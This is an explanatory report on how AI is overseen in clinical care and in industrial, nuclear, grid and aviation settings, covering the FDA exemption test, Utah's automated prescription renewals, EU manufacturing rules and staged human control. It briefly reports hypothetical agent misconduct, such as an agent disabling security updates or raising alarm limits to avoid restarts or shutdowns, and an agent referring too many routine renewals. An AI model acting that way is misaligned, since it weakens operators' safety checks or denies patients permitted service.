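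Paperwork needs the least checking by clinical staff, but the checker has to know what the document should contain. A nurse can check a request to a health insurer against the patient's record, but only someone who was at the consultation can tell that the draft note leaves out the patient's chest pain. Errors in paperwork can also affect treatment. If a draft discharge letter gives a dose of 50 milligrams instead of 5, the next doctor may prescribe the wrong dose, so a hospital should have a clinician check doses and allergies separately from the rest of the text.

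### Advice and the FDA's boundary

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some advisory software as a medical device and leaves the rest to the hospitals that use it. Congress drew the line in a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, and the FDA revised its guidance on it in January 2026. Advisory software escapes device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals such as a heart trace, or signals from a diagnostic test.
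2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It makes its recommendations to a health professional.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

An agent could meet all four conditions if it reads a patient's record, suggests a lower dose of a diabetes drug, and shows the doctor the kidney results and the guideline behind the suggestion. Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition, and software that advises patients directly fails the third. Advice in an emergency will usually fail the fourth, because the doctor has no time to check the reasoning. Under the January revision, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software just because it gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the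 software meets the other conditions.

The fourth condition covers the product and its intended use, so it doesn't protect patients from a badly run clinic. A hospital could buy software that gives clear explanations, allow its doctors only 40 seconds to read each one, and still be using an exempt product. The FDA also won't have examined an exempt product before sale, which leaves more of the testing to the hospital's own specialists.

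In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi, Kenya. Some clinicians had AI Consult, a tool that used an OpenAI language model to check the record at set points during the visit. It showed green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a possible safety problem, and the clinician made every decision. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the visits and found that clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

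At first, clinicians often left red warnings unresolved. Penda then arranged coaching by colleagues and gave clinicians feedback on how they used the tool, and the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved fell from more than a third to about a fifth. A clinic that installed the software without the coaching might therefore gain much less. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to report feeling better. OpenAI helped to run the study, the model is now old, and AI Consult had less freedom than an agent.

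### The Swedish mammography trial

The best test of a staffing arrangement in medicine also involved software that isn't an agent. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. Gommers and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026), compared this with an arrangement in which software first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with low and medium scores, and two read those with the highest score. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of the two arrangements.

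The researchers also counted interval cancers, the ones that doctors diagnose between one screening and the next.

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found more cancers, without an increase in false alarms. Counting interval cancers also revealed cancers that both the software and the radiologist had missed, which wasn't possible in the American lung-scan study.

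The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The results are consistent with anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. Most of the improvement from 73.8 to 80.5 per cent therefore comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, some of which might never have made the women ill. The trial is good evidence that a hospital can safely replace the second reader on most mammograms, but weaker evidence that doing so will help women live longer.

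The radiologists in the trial were fairly experienced and worked in one country with one software product. A clinic with newer staff can't assume the same result. The trial was too short to show whether radiologists lose skill over many years. It also doesn't support removing the first reader, since a radiologist looked at every image.

### Utah's trial of automatic prescription renewals

Utah has gone further and let an AI agent renew prescriptions. Since January 2026, residents have been able to use the service, run by the AI company Doctronic, for $4 a renewal. Under its "regulatory sandbox", the state can suspend particular rules so that a company can test a new technology.

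The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The agent checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. It then asks the patient whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days and sends it to a pharmacy. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled drugs.

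The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists 192 medicines in nine classes. They range from vitamins and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, blood thinners and heart failure drugs. The agreement also sets out three phases of review by doctors.

| Phase | Cases | Doctor's check |
|---|---|---|
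| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| Three | All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The agent must refer a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's answers conflict, if the case falls outside the guidelines, or if the medicine may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Pharmacists can also make checks that the agent can't, such as measuring the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug (Drug Topics, 2026).

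Two hundred and fifty patients is very few for 192 medicines, little more than one for each. Even if all 250 renewals were right, the true error rate could be as high as 1.2 per cent. In April, Deseret News (2026) reported a stricter condition, that the agent had to complete 250 renewals in each of the nine classes before leaving phase one. This is an improvement because blood thinners then have their own count. The accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes checking 10 per cent of cases, but the agreement requires checking all 1,000.

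### What the early results show

Before it began, Doctronic had compared its AI with doctors in 500 online urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81 per cent of them and its treatment plan in 99.2 per cent. But Doctronic's own staff took part in the study, which measured only agreement. Urgent care also differs from renewals, where the doctor has to notice what has changed since the last visit.

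In the first five months of the trial, the agent recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred 28 per cent to a doctor, for reasons such as complications or, TechTarget reports, a need for new laboratory tests. Doctronic's doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals. A second doctor reviewed the rest, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two agreed with the agent.

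The 97 per cent figure is too generous. The second doctor saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with the agent, so a second opinion could only raise the score. Doctronic should also have sent the second doctor a sample of the renewals that the first had approved. The doctors worked for Doctronic, too, though the state has since started an independent review.

The doctors judged 31 per cent of the referrals overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. Doing so would save doctors' time, but the count of reviewed cases should then restart, as it should after a model upgrade.

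Later figures are less favourable. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published in October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the agent completed fewer than 600. The 72 per cent probably covers only requests that reached a medical decision, since the agent turns patients away earlier if it can't confirm their identity or read the label. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, more than 2 per cent of all those the agent completed, both doctors disagreed with it over a safety concern. Doctronic says no patient has come to harm.

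The low numbers also affect the timetable. After seven months the trial was still in phase one. If only completed renewals count, the trial needs 250 for each of nine classes, or 2,250 in total, which would take almost three years at the pace of the first nine months. The agreement lasts one year and can be extended once, by up to another year. The state will have to extend the trial further, attract many more patients or accept weaker evidence.

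### Doctors' objections and the changes that followed

In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked for the trial's suspension. The board had learned of the agreement only after it took effect (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Perrone's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor. The state refused to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a doctor still approved every renewal and that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. The doctor's approval of every renewal is a good reason to let phase one continue, but it doesn't help to justify phase three.

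The main medical objection is that the agent has too little information. Surescripts lists the medicines that pharmacies have supplied, but it doesn't reliably include blood tests, blood pressure readings or a specialist's note that the patient should stop the drug. The agent can't refer a patient because of a bad kidney result it hasn't been given. The American College of Physicians adds that a renewal is often harder than it looks because it can depend on symptoms, laboratory results and other illnesses.

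State officials answered the critics in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026). They argue that ordinary renewals often get little scrutiny either. A covering doctor may approve a queue of them without looking at recent tests, and Utah's pharmacists can already give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's records alone. About 22 per cent of the state's adults have no regular primary care provider, and running out of medicine can also harm patients. The officials concede the critics' best point, that full records matter most for long-term illness, which the trial is meant to address.

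They recommended a compromise. Doctronic would ask patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment, and would record the reasons of those who refused. This seems reasonable for hay fever tablets. For riskier medicines the memorandum proposes stricter rules:

| Medicine | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Three drugs that prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned surgery, and refer any "yes" to a doctor; doctor's visit at about 90 days, then every six months; current blood tests on file |
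| Steroid tablets | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at 60 days and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Blood test within 30 days of the first refill; doctor's visit at 90 days |

Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised these concerns in public. Several clinicians had reviewed the list before launch and had some drugs removed, but flecainide stayed on it. One review by a few specialists was evidently not enough, since people outside the project caught what it had missed. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later confirmed that one drug had come off the list and that the process for certain others was clearer. The state and the board have also formed a joint working group.

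Utah is widening the experiment. It has allowed another company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric medicines. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that in October the state authorised an AI system to issue first prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that new trials that month had outside evaluators. Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

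An agent that renews a prescription by itself makes no recommendation to a health professional, so it seems unable to meet the third condition for exemption. But AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had asked the FDA for permission. A company planning the same service in another state may not get the same treatment.

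### Who answers for a wrong renewal

When a doctor wrongly renews a prescription, the patient knows who is responsible, the doctor can lose their licence, and the doctor's insurance can pay the claim. *When an Algorithm Renews a Prescription* (Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues, JAMA Internal Medicine, 2026) traces responsibility for algorithmic renewals in Utah through five parties: the developer, a contracted doctor who reviewed earlier cases, the state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms.

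Patients can still sue under the agreement. But the state's licensing division has promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the agent's renewals, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. In phase three, most prescriptions could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never saw the request and whose licence is not at risk. That is fair to the doctor, but it removes one of the usual reasons for refusing to be named on a poor system's prescriptions.

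Doctronic carries malpractice insurance, but its terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. For a patient who paid $4 and then had a serious bleed, the cap would be $200. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and its slides list changes to the terms among the improvements. At the end of August, however, Jaiswal and colleagues described terms that capped damages, required private arbitration and denied that any doctor–patient relationship existed.

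A clinic that wants to use such an agent could do better by naming one doctor for each class of medicine. That doctor would approve the referral rules, read the monthly sample and be able to suspend renewals in that class. The clinic would accept liability for the cases nobody reads, because it chose how many would go unread.

### Annex 22 and medicines manufacture

Medicines factories follow stricter rules than most clinics because one bad batch can reach thousands of patients. In the EU, a specialist called a Qualified Person must certify each batch before its release. In July 2025, the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22 for consultation, the first part of its manufacturing rules to deal specifically with AI. The details below come from that draft and may differ from the version in force.

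The draft covers AI models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It permits only models that stay fixed once in use and always give the same output for the same input. This excludes models that keep learning, and the draft states that generative AI and large language models should not be used for critical tasks. They may be used for other work, such as drafting a training document, if a qualified person takes responsibility for checking the output.

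In a camera system that inspects glass vials for particles, a fixed image model could decide which vials to reject. A language model could help write the report on a rejected batch, but it couldn't decide whether the batch was fit to sell. An agent that calls approved software for each measurement may still be less dependable than the software itself, because the agent chooses which measurement to make and might choose differently the next time.

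The draft requires process specialists, quality assurance staff, data scientists and IT staff to work together from the choice of model to daily operation. The process specialist has the largest role. For the vials, this person would describe the task and the full range of what the camera may capture, including each kind of glass, fill level and known defect, and would approve that description before acceptance testing starts. The manufacturer must keep and review the documents even if a supplier built and tested the model.

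The testing rules resemble good practice for an insurer's claims agent, but here an inspector can ask for proof of each step:

| Step | What the manufacturer has to document |
|---|---|
| Pass mark | Measures and limits set before the test, at least as good as the process the model replaces |
| Test cases | Why they represent the whole range of use, and how someone verified the right answers |
| Independence | That developers didn't use the test cases to build the model, and who had access to them |
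| Test | A plan approved in advance, the results, and an explanation of every departure from the plan |
| Reasons | Which features of the input led to each decision, so that a specialist can judge whether they make sense |
| Confidence | A threshold below which the model reports "undecided" |
| Operation | Checks that performance holds up and that the inputs still resemble the test cases |

To set the pass mark, the manufacturer has to know how well its present process works. If human inspectors catch 85 per cent of vials with glass particles, the camera has to catch at least that share. Many manufacturers can already measure this because they test their inspectors on vials with known defects. A hospital or an insurer that has never measured how accurate its own staff are would struggle to set a pass mark.

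The rule on independence is harder for a small firm to follow, because the engineer who trains the model may be the only person able to run the test. The draft allows someone who has seen the test cases to work on the model if they work with a colleague who hasn't. Once the camera is in use, the process specialist would have reason to check whether the original tests still apply if the firm changed its glass supplier.

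## Oversight in industrial control, energy and aviation

A medicines factory that finds particles in a vial can hold back the batch, but when a cooling pump fails at a chemical plant, the operator may have less than a minute before the reaction runs out of control. Power grids and aircraft can also fail faster than a person can work out what is wrong. Although pilots, air traffic controllers and nuclear reactor operators need personal licences and regular skills checks, engineers don't rely on them as the last defence.

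### Independent protection

In a chemical reactor, the ordinary control system keeps the temperature near its target. A separate protection system has its own sensor, logic and valve, and cuts off the feed if the temperature reaches a fixed limit. If the two systems shared a thermometer and it stuck at a reading below that limit, the control system could overheat the reactor without triggering the protection system.

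An agent can raise the risk of an accident even when a plant's independent protection is unchanged. Suppose the temperature reaches the limit once in ten years under the ordinary controls, and the protection fails one time in 1,000. An accident would then happen about once in 10,000 years on average. If an agent's adjustments push the temperature to the limit once a year, the average rises to about one accident in 1,000 years.

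The agent must also have no route to the protection system. In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant through an engineer's computer. An agent with an engineer's access rights could change the settings of such controllers by mistake.

### Why a language model is hard to fit into a safety case

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. For the chemical reactor, a safety case would list the ways the reaction could run out of control, the defences against each one, and the evidence that those defences work.

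Testing alone can't supply that evidence where failures must be extremely rare. Airliner designers aim to limit catastrophic failures of a system to about one per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. No one could test conventional flight software for that long either. Regulators accept it largely because engineers can trace the code to written requirements and check that it meets them.

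A language model has no such trail. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) regulates aircraft safety in the EU. Its paper for a September conference (EASA, 2026) explains that the behaviour of a system that learns from data depends heavily on that data and may be hard to describe fully through requirements. Evidence about one version of a model also may not apply to the next.

An engineer can avoid much of the problem by assuming that the model will produce the worst output it can, then showing that the plant stays safe anyway. This is fairly easy if the agent only writes reports, though an operator might act on a false one. It gets harder with each setting the agent can change.

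### The guidance on operational technology

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes, such as the flow of water through a dam. The main guidance on using AI there is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote with partners in six other countries. It concludes that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

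The agencies expect small predictive models to run close to the machinery and language models to run mostly in the business network, on data copied out of the plant. They prefer systems that send data out without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. A water company's agent could then read yesterday's pump data and draft a maintenance plan, but could not switch off a pump.

CISA and its partners also warn that operators may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, the problem Bainbridge described. They recommend training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor, a machine's vibration or their own senses, and to know what to do if the AI is wrong.

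False alarms can undermine this training. Suppose a company has 200 pumps, two of which will fail next month. If the AI flags 90 per cent of failing pumps and 5 per cent of healthy ones, it will produce about 12 alarms, and at most two will be real. Maintenance staff who keep finding healthy pumps may stop looking carefully. The agencies therefore advise operators to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

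Every process that uses AI needs a way to revert to conventional automation or manual control. The operator should decide in advance how badly the AI must perform before the plant reverts, and include possible AI failures in the plant's emergency procedures.

The guidance is voluntary and gives no figures on accidents. It also predates the current models, which may make fewer errors. Better models weaken the argument based on unreliability, but plant operators would still have to show that a model was reliable enough. The agencies doubt that present tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for this work.

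In May 2026, the Australian cybersecurity centre and its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It mainly concerns office IT and refers readers to the earlier guidance for governing AI in operational technology. It recommends giving agents more freedom in stages and taking it back after failures. It warns that an agent told to keep a system running might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. At a plant, an agent told to prevent shutdowns might similarly suggest raising the alarm limits.

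ASD's ACSC and its partners also want agents to stop and call a person when they are uncertain. This is sensible in an office, but in a plant stopping can itself be dangerous. If an agent stops adjusting a reactor's cooling, something else has to keep the coolant flowing. The process engineer should specify a safe state for each task, which might be the last approved setting for one task and a full shutdown for another.

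### What nuclear regulators have said

Nuclear regulators have mostly fitted AI into their existing approach to safety. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) outlined four levels of AI use in its *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2023). At the first two, a machine assists or augments a person's decisions. At the third, it makes decisions under a person's supervision, and at the fourth, it works with no human intervention. The plan prepares the NRC's staff to assess such systems but doesn't approve any.

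In 2024 the NRC and its British and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The regulators advise developers to consider how much autonomy a system has together with what would happen if it failed. The paper sets no new requirements.

Long-standing American nuclear rules restrict what an agent could do. Only licensed operators may handle the controls that directly affect a reactor's power. Anyone else who uses equipment that could affect it indirectly needs a licensed operator's knowledge and consent. The rules also require protection that still works when part of the control system fails. They don't ban automation, which reactors have used for decades. A 2025 presidential order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to revise its regulations, so a plant should check the current wording before relying on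 them.

Early uses of generative AI have been modest. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California would install Neutron Enterprise, Atomic Canyon's tool for searching the plant's technical documents. It is closer to a search engine than an agent, because it reads documents and changes nothing in the plant. The employee who asked the question still has to confirm that the answer is right, because a technician who follows an outdated procedure could fit the wrong part.

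### An agent for studying a power grid

An agent could do more of an engineer's work without touching the equipment. *PFAgent* (She, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that calculates how electricity would flow through a grid. An engineer might ask what happens to voltages if demand rises in one town, or whether the grid would keep working after losing any single line. The agent writes a program for a grid simulator, runs it in an isolated environment, and returns the results with the code and a log.

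The agent can read the simulator's manual, example programs and a file describing the grid. It can change demand, generation and connections in the simulated grid, but has no access to the real one. It doesn't need approval for each simulation because a mistake there does no damage. The engineer can edit the code, rerun any step, and decide whether to use the result.

She and colleagues tested the agent on 100 scenarios, each with three linked requests. The language model alone completed none of them, because its programs didn't run. With the manual, examples and other supporting software, the agent completed all 100. It first completed 61 per cent of a larger set of 164 scenarios, then all of them after the researchers used its failures to update its rules.

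The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers retested the agent on the same 164 scenarios that had produced the new rules. Nearly all the earlier failures were correct commands in the wrong format for the scoring program. For some requests, the software skips the language model and fills in a fixed template, so the scores partly reflect ordinary code. The test grids were also small, with between 5 and 39 connection points in most cases, while a national grid has thousands.

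The correct answers came from the same simulator and grid files that the agent used, so the test couldn't reveal an error in those files. If a damaged component meant that a real line could carry less power than its file shows, the agent's answer and the answer key would both list the line as safe. Someone who knows about the damage has to correct the file before anyone relies on the study.

### Levels of AI in aviation

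EASA sorts AI by how much authority it takes from the person using it. The table combines the levels in EASA's conference paper with the finer divisions in its March 2024 guidance.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Has no direct contact with it |
| 1A | Adds to the information a person has | Makes every decision and carries it out |
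| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Makes every decision and carries it out |
| 2A | Carries out tasks assigned in advance | Directs and watches it, and can override it at any time |
| 2B | Works towards a shared goal and adjusts the division of tasks | Keeps full oversight while coordinating with it |
| 3A | Makes and carries out decisions | Monitors it remotely and can step in |
| 3B | Makes and carries out decisions without supervision | Takes no part in the operation |

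In one Level 2B example, the AI controls an aircraft's speed during descent while the pilot controls its attitude, the angle at which it flies. The pilot does not touch the throttles but can override the AI and remains accountable for the flight.

EASA also grades components by how much harm a failure could cause, so a low level doesn't make a system acceptable for every purpose. In 2024 it said it would not at first allow AI trained on labelled examples in components with the most critical grades, including the top two for aircraft systems. An assistant that only advises the pilot could therefore be unacceptable if a wrong answer could lead to a crash.

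These levels are guidance, and the binding rules are still in preparation. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications to bring the AI Act's high-risk requirements into aviation. They cover Levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June, EASA (2026) published draft guidance on Level 3 for comment until 12 August.

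*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, describes two forms of oversight for Level 3. A person could supervise remotely and intervene when the system raises an alert, or a separate automatic system could supervise. Remote supervision fails if the AI doesn't detect its own mistake. An automatic supervisor could catch the mistake, but only if it doesn't share the fault, so it needs the same independence as the protection on a chemical reactor.

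EASA warns that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough, and suggests that regulators ask whether the person's role is realistic when something goes wrong. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, illustrate the danger, although the aircraft's software was conventional. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds if MCAS, a system that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor, activated wrongly. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator.

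### One change at a chemical plant

Suppose an agent reads a copy of a reactor's data and calculates that raising the temperature from 150 to 153°C would increase output by 2 per cent. The agent sends its proposal and the supporting data to the control room, but it can't change the temperature.

The process engineer has already approved a range of 145 to 155°C, based on the chemistry and the capacity of the cooling system. A proposal of 158°C would need a new engineering review. The engineer might also suspend changes within the range if a new batch of catalyst reacts faster than usual, which the agent's data may not show.

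The operator knows the plant's current condition and should reject the change if one of the cooling pumps is out for repair. Otherwise the operator enters 153°C. The control system accepts only values within the approved range.

The automatic protection cuts off the feed at 170°C. If the cooling fails and the temperature rises by 1°C every two seconds, it will reach that limit in 34 seconds from the new setting, compared with 40 from the old one. An operator can't be expected to find the cause and act in either time, so the engineer has to confirm that the protection would still work quickly enough from 155°C, the top of the approved range.

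| | Before the change | After the change | If the cooling fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Proposes 153°C | Compares the results with its forecast | Takes no action |
| Process engineer | Sets the approved range | Investigates unexpected results | Finds the cause before restart |
| Operator | Checks the plant and enters the setting | Watches and can return to 150°C | Follows the emergency procedure |
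| Automatic protection | Stands ready, after regular tests | Measures the temperature separately | Cuts off the feed at 170°C |

### Advice or bounded action

If the agent only makes recommendations, the operator has a chance to notice what the agent's data leave out, such as a pump under repair. This also keeps the operator involved in running the reactor and simplifies the safety case. But if the operator receives 40 proposals a shift and accepts them all, the agent is in practice controlling the plant, without the limits engineers would have put on an automatic controller.

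The alternative is to let the agent make small changes itself. For example, ordinary software could let the agent change the temperature by at most 1°C an hour, within a range of 148 to 152°C, and block every change while a pump is out. These limits protect the plant even when the operator is distracted. The engineer would have to consider combinations of changes as well as single ones, since an agent could stay within the range and still wear out a valve by adjusting it constantly.

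Industrial AI has worked within such limits. In 2018 Google said that AI was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres and saving, on average, about 30 per cent of the energy used for cooling. Separate software checked each action against safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. In 2022 the automation company Yokogawa reported that AI had controlled a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. Both companies were reporting on their own systems, which had narrow tasks and weren't language models. These reports are evidence for letting AI act within set limits, but not for letting an agent choose from many tools.

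CISA and its partners advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, partly because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also recommend checking whether an established technology would work before choosing AI. A plant should therefore start by using an agent only to advise operators, and let it act only where the engineer can show that the worst combination of permitted changes is safe and that waiting for an operator would cause a real loss. The reactor probably doesn't meet the second condition, since little is lost if a 2 per cent gain in output comes a few minutes later. If the plant wants automatic adjustments, a conventional controller could probably make them and would be much easier to justify in the safety case.
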